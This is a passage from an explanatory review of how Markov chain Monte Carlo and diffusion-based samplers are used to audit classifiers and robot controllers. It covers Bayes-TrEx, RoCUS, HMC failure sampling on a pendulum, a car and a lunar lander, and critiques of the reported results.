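$$r=\frac{w(t')\,q(t'\to t)}{w(t)\,q(t\to t')}.$$

The correction multiplies the ratio by 0.59 for the move from 0.7 to 0.6, and by 1.68 for the reverse move. If proposals are equally likely in both directions, the two $q$ terms cancel and the rule is the same as in step 4.

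In the other experiment, a robot arm has to reach a target in one of two boxes, on either side of a divider. The target's sideways coordinate can't lie in the gap between the boxes, which is 0.1 wide. Zhou and colleagues draw proposals with a standard deviation of 0.1 in that direction and let them land in either box. About a quarter of proposals from the inner edge of one box fall in the other, but almost none from the outer edge do, so the chain has to move inward before it can cross. If the steps had been ten times smaller, the chain would almost never have crossed, and the behaviour could have appeared to occur on only one side.

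### Random numbers inside the controller

When a controller uses random numbers, the program has to store them along with the task.

Take a controller whose action in state $s$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu(s)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(s)$. One can write the action as

$$\text{action}=\mu(s)+u\,\sigma(s), \qquad u\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

All the randomness is now in $u$. At each step of the chain, the program proposes a new task and new values of $u$, runs the controller, and accepts or rejects them together. The weight includes $p(u)$, the probability of the random numbers, so a jerky motion that occurs only with very unlikely numbers gets little weight. If the program discarded the stored values of $u$ and reran the current task, the score could change by chance, and the samples would no longer follow the posterior.

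The RRT planner is harder to handle because the number of random points it will need isn't known in advance. A chain that moves through a fixed-length list of numbers can't represent a varying number of points.

Zhou and colleagues imagine an infinitely long tape that lists, in order, every random point the planner could use. Given the whole tape, the planner is deterministic. The program doesn't need to store the whole tape because each run uses only the beginning.

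The tape starts empty. If an obstacle blocks the direct route, the program draws a random point for the planner and writes it on the tape, and it does this again whenever the planner needs another. The tape keeps every point drawn during the run, including those that didn't lead to a route. To make a proposal, the program shifts every recorded point a little, changes the task, and runs the planner again from the start of the tape. If the planner finishes early, it leaves the last entries unread. If it reaches the end of the tape without finding a route, the program adds new random points.

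The program draws new points from the distribution that the planner would use, so their prior and proposal probabilities cancel in the acceptance ratio and the new points don't bias the chain.

The idea applies to any program that uses an unknown number of random draws. *Affine Monads and Lazy Structures for Bayesian Programming* (2022) describes a general version, in which Metropolis-Hastings randomly changes parts of an infinite store of random numbers and evaluates only the parts that a run uses.

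Each entry on the tape affects what the later ones do. If a small shift makes an early connection fail, the remaining points attach to different branches of the tree, and the new trajectory can be unrelated to the old one. When the behaviour is rare, an unrelated trajectory usually doesn't show it and the program rejects the change, so long tapes are likely to slow the chain down.

### What a run costs

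Each step requires only one new run of the model, because the program can store the current input's weight. Booth and colleagues took 500 samples for each CLEVR search, which comes to about 31 minutes at 3.75 seconds per step. They chose 500 because rendering takes a lot of computation, and they describe when to stop a chain as an open problem.

Zhou and colleagues collected 10,000 samples in each run and discarded the first 5,000. Each run took one to three hours on an ordinary computer with one graphics card, or between 0.4 and 1.1 seconds per step. They consider this acceptable because developers would run the audit before deployment and don't need the examples immediately. They say these numbers are conservative and that a few thousand samples would usually be enough.

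Several chains can run at the same time on different machines, but each needs its own burn-in. To keep 5,000 samples in total, ten chains would each take 5,500 steps and keep 500. This would take a little over half as long as running a single chain, but would require 5.5 times as much computation.

The chain is more useful when the behaviour is rare. If 10% of ordinary tasks fall in the band around the target, 10,000 random tasks give about 1,000 independent examples. The chain's 5,000 kept samples include repeats and near-copies, so they may be no more useful than those 1,000. If only 0.1% of ordinary tasks fall in the band, 10,000 random tasks give about ten examples, and a chain that has found the right region can do much better.

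### What gradients would add

A random walk wastes most of its steps because it keeps reversing direction. After 100 steps it is typically only about ten step lengths from where it started. The steps also have to be short so that the chain stays among inputs with reasonable weights.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses the gradient to keep moving in a consistent direction. Neal (2011), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, compares it to a puck sliding without friction over a hilly surface. The puck's position is the current input, and the height of the surface is minus the logarithm of the weight, so inputs with high weight lie in the valleys. The program pushes the puck in a random direction and follows its path in short steps, using the gradient at each step to calculate how the slope changes the puck's velocity. The puck's final position is the proposal.

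If the program could calculate the path perfectly, it would accept every proposal, because the puck's total energy would stay the same. The short steps introduce small errors, so the program still applies a Metropolis test at the end. But it can accept a proposal far from the current input, which a random walk rarely can. For the handwritten digits, Booth and colleagues used the No-U-Turn sampler, a version of HMC that automatically ends the path when the puck starts to turn back.

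Neal compared HMC with random-walk Metropolis on a bell curve with 100 variables, some a hundred times as spread out as others. Each HMC proposal took 150 short steps, and he ran 150 random-walk updates for each one. After 1,000 HMC proposals, HMC's estimates of the averages were about ten times as accurate for most variables.

The gap grows with the number of variables, $d$. When Neal adds independent variables, the number of updates needed for a nearly independent sample rises in proportion to $d$ for random-walk Metropolis and to $d^{1/4}$ for HMC. Going from 3 variables to 300 would multiply the work by 100 for the random walk and by about 3 for HMC, not counting the extra computation each run needs. Real problems aren't built from independent variables, so these figures are only a guide.

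Later research has widened the theoretical gap between samplers with and without gradients. As the number of variables $d$ grows, the variance of a random-walk proposal has to shrink as $1/d$. For the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), a simpler method that takes one gradient step at a time, the variance has to shrink only as $1/d^{1/3}$. *Optimal scaling of MCMC algorithms* (Dobson, Sanz-Serna and Zygalakis, 2026) constructs related gradient-based proposals whose variance hardly has to shrink.

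Bayes-TrEx and RoCUS can do without much of this because they keep the number of variables small. Booth and colleagues say Bayes-TrEx is limited to generators with few latent variables because sampling in large latent spaces is an unsolved problem.

Gradients help much less when the behaviour has several separate causes. Each kind of situation that produces it is a mode, a region of high weight surrounded by low weight. Inside one mode, the gradient contains almost no information about where the others are. Mangoubi, Pillai and Smith (2018), in *Does Hamiltonian Monte Carlo mix faster than a random walk*, study a distribution made of two bell curves centred on −1 and 1. As the curves get narrower, HMC and random-walk Metropolis slow down at the same rate, with speeds roughly proportional to $e^{-1/(2\sigma^2)}$, where $\sigma$ is the width of each curve. Halving the width from 0.5 to 0.25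 makes moving between the curves about 400 times slower for either method.

This matters for audits because a tester often wants to know all the ways a system can go wrong. HMC explores one of these more quickly, but it may be no better at finding the others.

### A test on three simulated systems

*Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) uses HMC to search for failures. The method samples the disturbances, such as gusts or sensor errors, that push a system off course at each moment of a run. The prior describes how likely each sequence of disturbances is. The target is the failure distribution, which is the distribution of runs given that the system fails.

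Every safe run has zero weight, so this target has the same defect as an exact level set, and Delecki and colleagues solve it in much the same way as the MIT group. They define a distance to failure $\Delta$ for each safe run, for instance how far the car was from hitting the pedestrian, and give partial credit for near misses:

$$\log w = \log \mathcal{N}(\Delta \mid 0,\epsilon)+\log p(x).$$

Here $x$ is the sequence of disturbances and $\epsilon$ is the variance of the bell curve. A run that fails has a distance of zero and gets full credit, however badly it fails. Values of $\epsilon$ between 0.01 and 0.1 worked well.

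Smoothing can produce many samples that are near misses instead of failures, because near misses can be much more common. Delecki and colleagues give the example of a single number that follows a standard normal distribution and counts as a failure above 5 or below -5. Only about 8% of the samples from the smoothed distribution would be failures with $\epsilon=0.1$, and about half would be with $\epsilon=0.01$.

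The three systems were:

- **A pendulum** that a neural network balances upright. Random pushes disturb it every tenth of a second for five seconds. They are usually about a twentieth of the maximum force that the controller can apply. A tilt of 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, counts as a failure, because the motor is then too weak to bring the pendulum back.
- **A self-driving car** approaching a pedestrian at a crossing. The disturbances are errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed, together with changes in how the pedestrian walks. A collision counts as a failure.
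- **A lunar lander** with noisy readings of its altitude, sideways speed and rotation. Landing at more than six metres per second counts as a failure.

Delecki and colleagues ran separate HMC chains of 1,000 samples each to cover several modes, using ten chains for the pendulum, twenty for the car and thirty for the lander. They compared HMC with plain Monte Carlo, which draws disturbances from the prior and records what happens, and with Particle Gibbs, an MCMC method for time series that uses no gradients.

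They also measured how widely the failures were spread. They laid a grid over the space of disturbance sequences and found the distance $d_j$ from each of the $n$ grid points to the nearest sampled failure, counting any distance larger than the grid spacing $g$ as $g$. Coverage is then

$$C=1-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\min(d_j,g)}{g}.$$

It is 1 if there is a failure at every grid point and 0 if no failure is within one grid spacing of any grid point.

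| System | Method | Samples that fail | Coverage | Total time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | HMC | 98% | 0.75 | 22 |
| Pendulum | Particle Gibbs | 0.02% | 0.0002 | 27 |
| Pendulum | Plain Monte Carlo | 0.3% | 0.024 | 2 |
| Car | HMC | 78% | 0.020 | 40 |
| Car | Particle Gibbs | 17% | 0.00001 | 40 |
| Car | Plain Monte Carlo | 0.05% | 0.000000001 | 3 |
| Lander | HMC | 16% | 0.21 | 375 |
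| Lander | Particle Gibbs | 0.024% | 0.0032 | 810 |
| Lander | Plain Monte Carlo | 0.003% | 0.000015 | 13 |

For the pendulum, about 9,800 of HMC's 10,000 samples (98%) were failures, compared with about 30 from plain Monte Carlo and 2 from Particle Gibbs. HMC took eleven times as long as plain Monte Carlo, so it produced roughly 30 times as many failures per minute. Delecki and colleagues report a smaller advantage, 5 to 10 times, but the failure shares and total times in their table suggest a larger one.

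The failures showed that, with this controller, the pendulum was easier to topple in one direction than the other. In the easier direction, it usually fell straight over. Toppling it the other way took more unusual disturbances, and it sometimes paused before falling. Thirty failures found by random drawing showed this much less clearly.

For the car, all three methods found collisions caused by bad sensor readings. Only HMC also found collisions in which the pedestrian's own movement played a large part. In extreme cases, the car had stopped and the pedestrian walked into it. A designer may learn little about the car's safety from these cases, but still has to decide whether they count as the car's failures.

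In the lander's most likely failure, the altitude reading was first slightly too low and then too high, so the lander did not increase its thrust at the critical moment.

### How much of the difference comes from gradients?

The sampler probably loses less without gradients than the table suggests, because Particle Gibbs is a poor stand-in for random-walk Metropolis. Particle Gibbs runs many copies of the system forward together (Delecki and colleagues used 1,000), duplicates the promising ones and drops the others, and always keeps the previous trajectory among them. By the end, most of the surviving copies share the same early history. *Particle Gibbs with Ancestor Sampling* (2014) shows that the early part of a trajectory then rarely changes from one sample to the next. It also shows that breaking the old trajectory into pieces largely solves this. *MCMC for State Space models* (2025)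 reports the same weakness in a model of changing volatility. On the pendulum, Particle Gibbs found fewer failures than random drawing, so beating it is weak evidence about gradient-free sampling in general. A better test would give random-walk Metropolis the same smoothed target and the same amount of computing time.

HMC also has a problem that isn't obvious from the table. Plain Monte Carlo is inefficient, but the failures it finds are fair draws from the failure distribution. For the pendulum, their average log-likelihood was −18.4, while HMC's failures averaged −24.7. That gap is too large to be chance and suggests that HMC returned too many improbable failures. Failures in the harder direction averaged −28.1 and those in the easier direction −17.4, so about two-thirds of HMC's samples must have come from the harder direction. This is probably because each chain stayed in the direction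 where it started and contributed 1,000 samples, however improbable failures in that direction were.

HMC did well at finding different kinds of failure, but its samples are misleading about how often each kind occurs. We can't use the car's results to tell whether this happens elsewhere, because the published average for plain Monte Carlo is higher than the published maximum, which is impossible.

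The biggest restriction of HMC is that the simulator must be differentiable from beginning to end. Delecki and colleagues wrote theirs to allow automatic differentiation, and they say the method is limited to systems where this is possible. The lander's original controller was a table of actions, which has no useful gradient, so they trained a neural network to imitate the table and tested the network instead. Any failure they found might therefore come from the network and not the table. With random-walk Metropolis, they could have tested the table itself.

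### Making better use of each run

A tester can also speed up the search without gradients. Poppelaars and van Daalen compared several gradient-free samplers on artificial problems, including landscapes with many peaks in three, five and eight dimensions. Differential evolution did best when they tuned it to accept about a quarter of its proposals. It runs many chains at once and bases each chain's moves on the differences between the positions of others, so the steps automatically become longer in directions where the posterior is wide. The test functions were quick to compute and had few variables, so the results may not hold for thirty obstacle coordinates and a robot that reacts abruptly.

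*The No-Underrun Sampler* (2025) uses long paths, as the No-U-Turn sampler does, but follows straight lines in random directions, so it needs no gradient. It can also evaluate many points on a line in parallel, which would help a tester with several machines and a slow simulator. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) and earlier work found that gradient-free MCMC performs poorly with large numbers of variables, so other researchers train a neural network to generate failures directly.

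The tester can also train a fast approximation of the model and use it to screen proposals. The program runs the real model only on proposals that pass, then applies a second test that corrects for the approximation's errors. If the chain would otherwise reject three-quarters of its proposals, a very good approximation could avoid up to three-quarters of the runs. A poor one would avoid few runs and might reject the unusual inputs that the tester is looking for, so the chain would take longer to reach them.

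Neal recommends combining the two kinds of sampler, using HMC for the variables that have gradients and alternating it with other updates for the rest. With a differentiable renderer, for example, HMC could move the objects in a CLEVR scene and Metropolis steps could change their colours.

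## What has this sampling shown about classifiers?

Most of the evidence comes from the Bayes-TrEx experiments, in which Booth and colleagues audited classifiers for three collections of images. CLEVR contains rendered scenes, MNIST contains small grey pictures of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of the same size showing ten classes of clothing, shoes and bags. The CLEVR classifier, which the collection's creators had published, is right only about 60% of the time. Booth and colleagues trained their own networks for the other two collections.

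### Where the realistic images came from

For CLEVR, the prior was the procedure that generates random scene descriptions. For the digits and clothes, the group trained two kinds of generator, each with five latent variables.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains one network to reduce each picture to five numbers and another to rebuild the picture from them. The second network can then turn random numbers into new pictures, which tend to be blurry. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against another network trained to tell generated pictures from real ones, and its pictures are sharper.

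The group measured the difference between generated and real pictures with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is lower when their statistics are more alike. On MNIST, the GAN scored 11.8 and the VAE 72.3. On Fashion-MNIST, they scored 29.4 and 87.9.

A tester can use a prior other than the classifier's training data. Booth and colleagues tried four arrangements, each to answer a different question.

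| Prior compared with the training data | Example | Question |
|---|---|---|
| The same | All ten digits | What do typical confident or ambiguous inputs look like? |
| Narrower | Digits without any 1s | What else does the classifier confidently call a 1? |
| Partly overlapping | CLEVR scenes with cones added and cubes removed | What happens when new objects appear among familiar ones? |
| Entirely different | A classifier that has seen five digits, tested on the other five | What happens when every input is unfamiliar? |

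### Confident mistakes

As a first check, the group left every class in the prior and sampled inputs on which the classifier was confident. For digits, the classifier's average confidence in the requested digit was at least 99.8%, and the published samples all show the right digit. Sampling was harder on CLEVR, where scenes requested as "two blue spheres" averaged 89% confidence, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points.

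Another experiment removed a class from the prior and sampled for inputs that the classifier still assigned to that class with high confidence. For CLEVR, the classifier's average confidence was 93% for "one cube", 97% for "one cylinder" and 84% for "one sphere", although the sampled scenes contained no objects of the named shape. In one scene of three cylinders and two spheres, the classifier gave "one cube" a probability of 93.5%, apparently because of a shiny red cylinder at the front.

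The search for "two cylinders" went badly, with samples averaging only 54.5% confidence and a standard deviation of 23 points. With a tolerance of 0.05, a scene at 54.5% gets about $10^{-18}$ of the weight of a perfect match, so a chain already among confident mistakes would practically never visit one. The chains probably spent much of their 500 steps moving towards the target, or got stuck on the way. Some of the scenes were still useful. Booth and colleagues show confident "two cylinders" mistakes from the search, while the 15,000 images in the CLEVR test set contain none.

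For the digits and clothes, each GAN was trained on pictures of nine classes, with a different class left out each time. The classifiers were trained on all ten. The digit classifier labelled some thin 8s as 1s, some 6s as 0s, and certain styles of 6 and 9 as 4s, all with high confidence. Most of the clothes classifier's mistakes were between similar classes, such as sneakers and ankle boots, but it also labelled chunky shoes as bags.

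The search for things the classifier would mistake for trousers failed, possibly because there are hardly any. Of the 802 confident errors on the Fashion-MNIST test set, only three are in the trousers class.

Removing a class guarantees a mistake only when a program controls exactly what is in the picture. A GAN that has never seen a 1 can still draw an 8 so thin that anyone would read it as a 1, and a classifier that labels it a 1 is arguably correct. The group notes that a person might make the same mistakes with some of these digits. Someone therefore has to look at the handwritten samples before counting them as errors.

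### Cones, bags and other unfamiliar things

A classifier has to spread its probability over the classes it was trained on, so it can't label a new kind of object "none of these". Ideally, its confidence would drop instead. Booth and colleagues tested this by adding cones, which appear in no CLEVR training image, to the CLEVR scenes.

With cubes removed and cones added, sampling produced scenes that the classifier rated as containing one cube with an average confidence of 98%. Results were similar for cylinders (96%) and spheres (97%). Sampling also produced scenes without any cubes that the classifier rated as containing five cubes with 92% confidence, though this took 1,500 samples instead of the usual 500. Almost all the published examples contain cones.

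For the digits, they trained a classifier on 0, 1, 3, 6 and 9 and a GAN on 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8. They then searched for images that the classifier would confidently assign to each of its five classes. They found such images for every class, with average confidences between 97.6% and 99.5%. They considered few of these mistakes reasonable, probably because digits look so different.

The Fashion-MNIST version used a classifier trained on pullovers, dresses, sandals, shirts and ankle boots. The GAN produced T-shirts, trousers, coats, sneakers and bags. As expected, the classifier labelled sneakers as sandals or ankle boots. It also confidently labelled various bags as sandals, shirts and ankle boots.

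Booth and colleagues say that the test set does not reveal this last problem, because the table of test errors shows no bags classified as ankle boots. But that table seems to describe the ordinary ten-class classifier, which was trained on bags. The classifier that confused bags with boots was trained on only five classes, and bags were not among them. It would be fairer to run this five-class classifier on the real bags in the test set, which might well reveal the same mistake without any sampling.

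These experiments show that high confidence is no sign that an input is familiar, but not how often unfamiliar inputs get high confidence. The sampler searches only for confident cases, so it would return a full set of examples whether the classifier was overconfident about half of the cones or one in ten thousand.

### Ambiguous images

The group also looked for images on which a classifier is evenly split between two classes. Using VAEs as priors, they found such images for 38 of the 45 pairs of digits and 28 of the 45 pairs of clothing classes. They found none for 0 and 7, which look very different.

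They compared this with the test sets, counting an image as ambiguous if the classifier gave two classes between 40% and 60% each. Of the 10,000 test images of digits, only 12 were ambiguous, and these covered 10 pairs of classes. Of the 10,000 images of clothes, 162 were ambiguous, covering 12 pairs.

The search rarely succeeded with GANs as priors. This may be because the GAN makes it hard for the chain to move around, or because the classifier is hardly ever undecided about sharp, realistic digits.

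To test whether the original classifier or the sampler explained the missing images, the group trained another classifier to be undecided. For a picture of the digit $i$, its training target was 50% for $i$ and 50% for $i+1$, with 9 paired with 0. The same search with the same GAN then succeeded for all ten pairs, so they concluded that the original classifier was the cause, not the sampler.

The experiment shows that the sampler can work with this GAN, but the test is easy. The new classifier is undecided between 0 and 1 on almost every picture of a 0, so about a tenth of the GAN's pictures qualify, and random drawing would find plenty. A sampler could pass this test and still miss a tiny ambiguous region. The test set better supports the group's conclusion. The original classifier was undecided on only about one real digit in 800, so it does seem to make few ambiguous predictions on realistic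 pictures.

The coverage of 38 digit pairs may partly reflect how blurry the VAE's images are. A classifier can easily give similar probabilities to 3 and 8 for a smudge halfway between them, but people seldom write such smudges. The effect is even clearer in a search for images to which the classifier gives all ten digits equal probability. The search found such images, but they are very blurry and don't look much like handwriting.

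The comparison with the test set is also uneven, because the search used at least 90,000 pictures, at 2,000 samples per pair, while the test set has 10,000. A better baseline would have been 90,000 random pictures from the same VAE. This would have shown how much of the coverage came from the sampler and how much from the generator.

On CLEVR, the group found no ambiguous scenes. They take this as a sign that the classifier is overconfident, since it is wrong about 40% of the time and one would expect it to be unsure fairly often. However, they did not run a check like the one for the GAN, so ambiguous scenes may exist that the chain missed.

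The group also generated images for uneven splits, at intervals of ten percentage points between 8 and 9 and between T-shirt and trousers. From 8 to 9, the lower loop gradually shrank to a single stroke. Most of the images between T-shirt and trousers had both short sleeves and two legs. Legs appeared even when the target was 90% T-shirt and 10% trousers, so they seem to affect the trousers score strongly.

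An image that is ambiguous to a classifier may look clear to a person. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*. They made about 20,000 images of digits with a diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. They steered each image so that one classifier rated two digits about equally likely, or so that two classifiers gave different answers. They then asked people which digit they saw, and kept 116,715 answers from 246 participants.

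People disagreed to some degree about more than half of the images. In most cases, they mainly chose one or both of the intended digits. But how much they disagreed was almost unrelated to how undecided the classifier was. For one network, the rank correlation was 0.08, where 1 would mean that people and the network ranked the images in the same order. The correlation was probably low partly because the images were chosen to make the classifier undecided, so its uncertainty varied less among them. After Wei and colleagues trained the network further on people's answers, the correlation rose to 0.74.

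### Wrong labels in the test set

A developer could also look for confident mistakes in the test set. Booth and colleagues tried this by counting errors made with at least 85% confidence.

The researchers found 84 images in the MNIST test set where the classifier disagreed with the label. After looking at these images, they judged that the classifier was right and the label wrong in 60 of them, which left 24 real mistakes in 10,000 images. Sixty wrong labels would be 0.6% of the test set, which is a lot for such a widely used collection, but the figure depends on the researchers' own reading of the digits.

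For Fashion-MNIST, they checked up to ten confident errors from each class, 93 in total. They attributed 42 of these to the label, although an appendix gives the number as 52. In CLEVR, the program that makes the scenes also makes the labels, so all 28 confident errors they counted were mistakes by the classifier.

For the digits, the test set contained few real examples of confident mistakes, and a developer would have to pick them out from a larger number of wrong labels. The case for sampling is weaker for Fashion-MNIST. About half of the errors the group checked were real, so the 802 confident errors probably include several hundred real ones. A developer could learn how that classifier usually fails just by looking at those.

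### Does domain adaptation make a model overconfident?

Booth and colleagues also used sampling to compare two models that learned to classify digits from SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, and then had to classify the handwritten digits of MNIST. The baseline model trained only on the labelled photographs. The other used ADDA (adversarial discriminative domain adaptation), which also trains on handwritten digits without their labels, so that the model learns to treat both kinds of picture alike.

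ADDA was more accurate overall, classifying 71% of MNIST digits correctly compared with 61% for the baseline. The group then used a GAN to generate digits on which each model was highly confident, and labelled 100 per model by hand, ten for each class. The baseline was right on 80% of its digits and ADDA on 72%. They concluded that ADDA was more overconfident.

A hundred images per model is too few to support this. The gap is 8 percentage points. If the images are independent, its standard error is

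$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80\times0.20}{100}+\frac{0.72\times0.28}{100}}\approx 0.06,$$

or 6 points. A gap at least this large would occur nearly one time in five even if both models were equally accurate on such images.

The images may not be independent, because a chain can stay among similar images for a long time. In the published examples, every image that ADDA confidently called a 1 was a 0. If the same was true of the ten such images that the group labelled, this confusion accounts for 10 of ADDA's 28 mistakes. The confusion could be a serious weakness of the model, or the chain may just have stayed among the 0s.

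Sampling probably wasn't needed for this question. MNIST has 10,000 labelled test digits, and confident predictions are usually common. If each model was confident on half of them, comparing its answers with the labels would have brought the standard error below one percentage point.

### Asking other questions about a model

Kıral, Aydın and Birbil (2025), in *Generating Samples to Question Trained Models*, extend the idea beyond confidence. The tester writes a function $G(x)$ that is low for inputs that answer the question. The program then looks for a distribution $p$ over inputs that keeps the average of $G$ low while staying as spread out as possible:

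$$\min_p\ \mathbb{E}_p[G]-\tau H(p), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p^*(x)\propto e^{-G(x)/\tau}.$$

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy, a measure of spread, and $\tau$ is the temperature. Lowering the temperature gives inputs that fit the question more closely but vary less. Physicists call $p^*$ a Gibbs distribution.

The relaxed posterior of Bayes-TrEx is a special case of the general formula. If $\tau$ is 1 and $G$ is the squared mismatch divided by $2\sigma^2$, minus the logarithm of the prior, then $e^{-G}$ is the prior times the partial credit for a near match. The general formula doesn't require a prior, but if the tester leaves it out, all inputs with the same mismatch get the same weight, however strange they are.

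Kıral and colleagues solve one case by hand, a linear regression in which the parameters also follow a distribution. The tester asks for inputs with the output $w$. The answer is a bell curve centred on

$$\bar x+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,\hat y)}{\tau+\mathrm{Var}(\hat y)}\,(w-\bar y),$$

where $\bar x$ is the average training input, $\bar y$ is the average prediction $\hat y$ on the training data, and the covariance says which way to move the input to change the prediction. The centre moves from the average input towards inputs with the requested output, but stops short of it, as in the worked example with a target of 3. There, the prior held the samples back. Here it is the uncertainty about the parameters, because different plausible parameters disagree more about inputs that are far from the training data. A single trained network has no such uncertainty, so its samples need some other restriction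 to stay realistic.

For tabular data, Kıral and colleagues mostly require only that each feature stay within its observed range. They sample with Langevin dynamics, which follows the gradient of $G$ and adds random noise at each step. They tried several questions.

**Risky samples** are inputs for which a classifier predicts a probability close to a chosen value. Kıral and colleagues generated 500 of them for a neural network trained to sort credit applicants into "good" and "bad" using about 10,500 records with 23 features each. The target was a 50% probability of being "bad", and the network's predictions averaged 52.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. Most of the generated applicants had opened their first credit account about 400 months (33 years) earlier, while real applicants varied much more. The researchers infer that the network's predictions are ambiguous for applicants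 with long credit histories.

That inference needs a comparison they don't report. Without a realistic prior, the sampler can combine a 33-year credit history with any values of the other 22 features, including combinations no real applicant has. Real applicants with long histories may be easy for the network to classify. The group could check this by looking up those applicants' scores in the original records.

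**Parameter-sensitive samples** are inputs whose classification would flip if the network's parameters changed slightly. The function is

$$G(x)=\int \ell\big(y_\theta(x),\,1-y_{\theta^*}(x)\big)\,q(\theta)\,d\theta,$$

where $\theta^*$ stands for the trained parameters, $y_{\theta^*}(x)$ is the original decision (0 or 1), and $\ell$ measures the difference between two answers. The program draws altered parameters $\theta$ from a bell curve $q$ around $\theta^*$, and $G$ is low if the altered networks give the opposite decision. These applicants resembled the risky ones in some features but not in others. The number of credit checks in the previous six months, for example, was usually low among the risky applicants but varied widely among the sensitive ones. This suggests that retraining could change the decision for people whose scores don't look borderline.

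**Model-contrasting samples** are inputs on which two models disagree. On the same credit data, a logistic regression and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, agreed on 94.5% of test cases. Sampling generated applicants for whom the two models always gave opposite answers. On house prices, two models that made nearly identical predictions on test data diverged for houses with many bathrooms and storeys. A buyer choosing between two models with similar scores may find such samples useful. However, the credit models also disagreed on 5.5% of the real test cases, or 55 in every 1,000, and a tester can read those without generating anything.

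For digits, Kıral and colleagues searched through the latent variables of a VAE, as Bayes-TrEx does. When they looked for images that one network would classify as a 0 and another as a 1, they got shapeless figures with features of both digits. They warn that their samples may break hidden rules of the data and be unrepresentative. For instance, a generated applicant could have more accounts paid late than accounts in total.

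### Diffusion models as the prior

Modern image generators produce far more realistic pictures than the small VAEs and GANs used in Bayes-TrEx. They could therefore make better priors, but they are harder to sample from.

A diffusion model removes noise from a picture over many steps, and the classifier can judge only the finished picture. To get a particular result, a sampler has to steer long before that. Most methods guess the finished picture from the unfinished one and run the classifier on the guess. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (Jain, Sareen and colleagues, 2025) found that these guesses are essentially random in the noisiest steps, even on a simple two-dimensional problem.

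Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, tested the consequences. The target was the diffusion model's distribution multiplied by a classifier's probability for a class, much like a Bayes-TrEx request for confident inputs. A method that followed the classifier's gradient often produced pictures that the diffusion model would never make. Methods that keep a population of pictures and copy the promising ones tended to produce little variety. When the target was even digits, one of these methods produced too many 2s and too few 4s.

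Jain and colleagues' method keeps a tree of the partly finished pictures it has tried. When it finishes a picture, it passes the score back to the steps that led there, so later attempts choose better branches. It does not use the classifier's gradient, and its samples approach the right distribution as the number of attempts grows. The distance between its images and real images of the requested class was smaller than for the best of four other methods, by about 64% for single digits and 19% for CIFAR-10.

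*Diffusion Tree Sampling* uses the classifier as a guide and doesn't audit it. An auditor could use the same algorithm, but the choice of sampler would matter a great deal. *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?* (2026) reports that popular approximations produce different kinds of image in the wrong proportions. They can also produce images that don't meet the request, or that meet it but have no support in the prior. An auditor could mistake an image of this last kind for a realistic failure of the classifier.

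*Outsourced Diffusion Sampling* (Venkatraman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) leaves the generator unchanged and searches its random inputs, as Bayes-TrEx does. It proves that this gives the correct distribution over pictures even if many inputs lead to the same picture. It trains a diffusion model to propose good inputs instead of running a chain. The training needs only the score of each finished picture and no gradients.

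One study compared a trained sampler with HMC on two face generators, one with 512 random inputs and the other with 5,120. Each method looked for faces that matched a short description, such as "old man with glasses", and a separate model scored the matches. On the smaller generator, the average score was −1.5 for random faces, −0.6 for HMC and 1.2 for the trained sampler. HMC sometimes got stuck among poor matches, and it did badly throughout on the larger generator. The trained sampler's faces were less varied than HMC's. This may be because they fit the description better, but the sampler may also have missed some kinds of face that would have fitted.

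Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) audit classifiers in *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models*. Their program, RiskyDiff, uses a diffusion model to generate a picture of a given category, and uses the classifier's gradient to push each step towards a wrong answer. It also steers the picture towards matching the category's name. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, they generated 20,000 pictures, and a standard classifier got 71.5% of them wrong. Some of the mistakes are easy to understand, such as the one on a picture of a gorilla whose face is lit so that it resembles a black-and-white monkey.

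The error rate depends on how hard the program pushes. In tests on another collection, the classifier got 7% of the pictures wrong with a very weak push, 40% with the usual one and 74% with the strongest. But above twice the usual strength, many more pictures no longer looked like their category, and the classifier isn't wrong to call an "airplane" something else if it doesn't look like an airplane. The 71.5% therefore doesn't measure how often the classifier fails in use, and the pictures don't follow any stated posterior distribution.

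Another approach, used in *Explaining in Diffusion* by Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, edits existing photographs. A language model that can read images lists features of a subject, such as the shape of an animal's ears. A diffusion model adds or changes these features one at a time, and the program keeps those that change the classifier's score the most. Adding a collar made a pet classifier much more likely to label the animal a dog, perhaps because collars were more common on the dogs in its training photographs. The program found this from a general list of features, without a tester having to suspect collars first. The search covers only the features on that list, and it doesn't estimate how often the classifier labels real cats with collars as dogs.

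## What has this sampling shown about robot controllers?

The main evidence about robots comes from the RoCUS experiments, in which Zhou and colleagues audited four kinds of controller on two simulated tasks: driving across an arena full of obstacles, and reaching under a table divider with a robot arm. They describe two of the findings as unexpected, even though they had built all the controllers themselves.

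### Four kinds of controller

Imitation learning trains a neural network to copy examples of a job done well. In the arena, the network receives the robot's position and the distance to the nearest obstacle in 16 directions, and it picks one of 100 headings for the next step. Zhou and colleagues made it pick from a list because some examples go left around an obstacle and others go right. A network trained to output a single angle with the smallest average error would steer between the two, straight into the obstacle.

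In reinforcement learning, the robot tries out actions without being given examples, and training strengthens the actions that earn a reward. The arm's reward depends on how close its hand gets to the target. The network takes the joint angles and the positions of the hand and target as input, then moves all seven joints a little. It adds random noise to its actions during training, but Zhou and colleagues switched this off for the audit.

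Dynamical-system modulation is a formula and involves no training in itself. It starts from the simplest possible rule, which is to head straight for the target, and bends the motion near obstacles. The bending splits the robot's velocity into a part along the line from the obstacle's centre and a part along the obstacle's surface, and multiplies them by

$$\lambda_{\text{centre}}=1-\frac{1}{\Gamma}, \qquad \lambda_{\text{surface}}=1+\frac{1}{\Gamma}.$$

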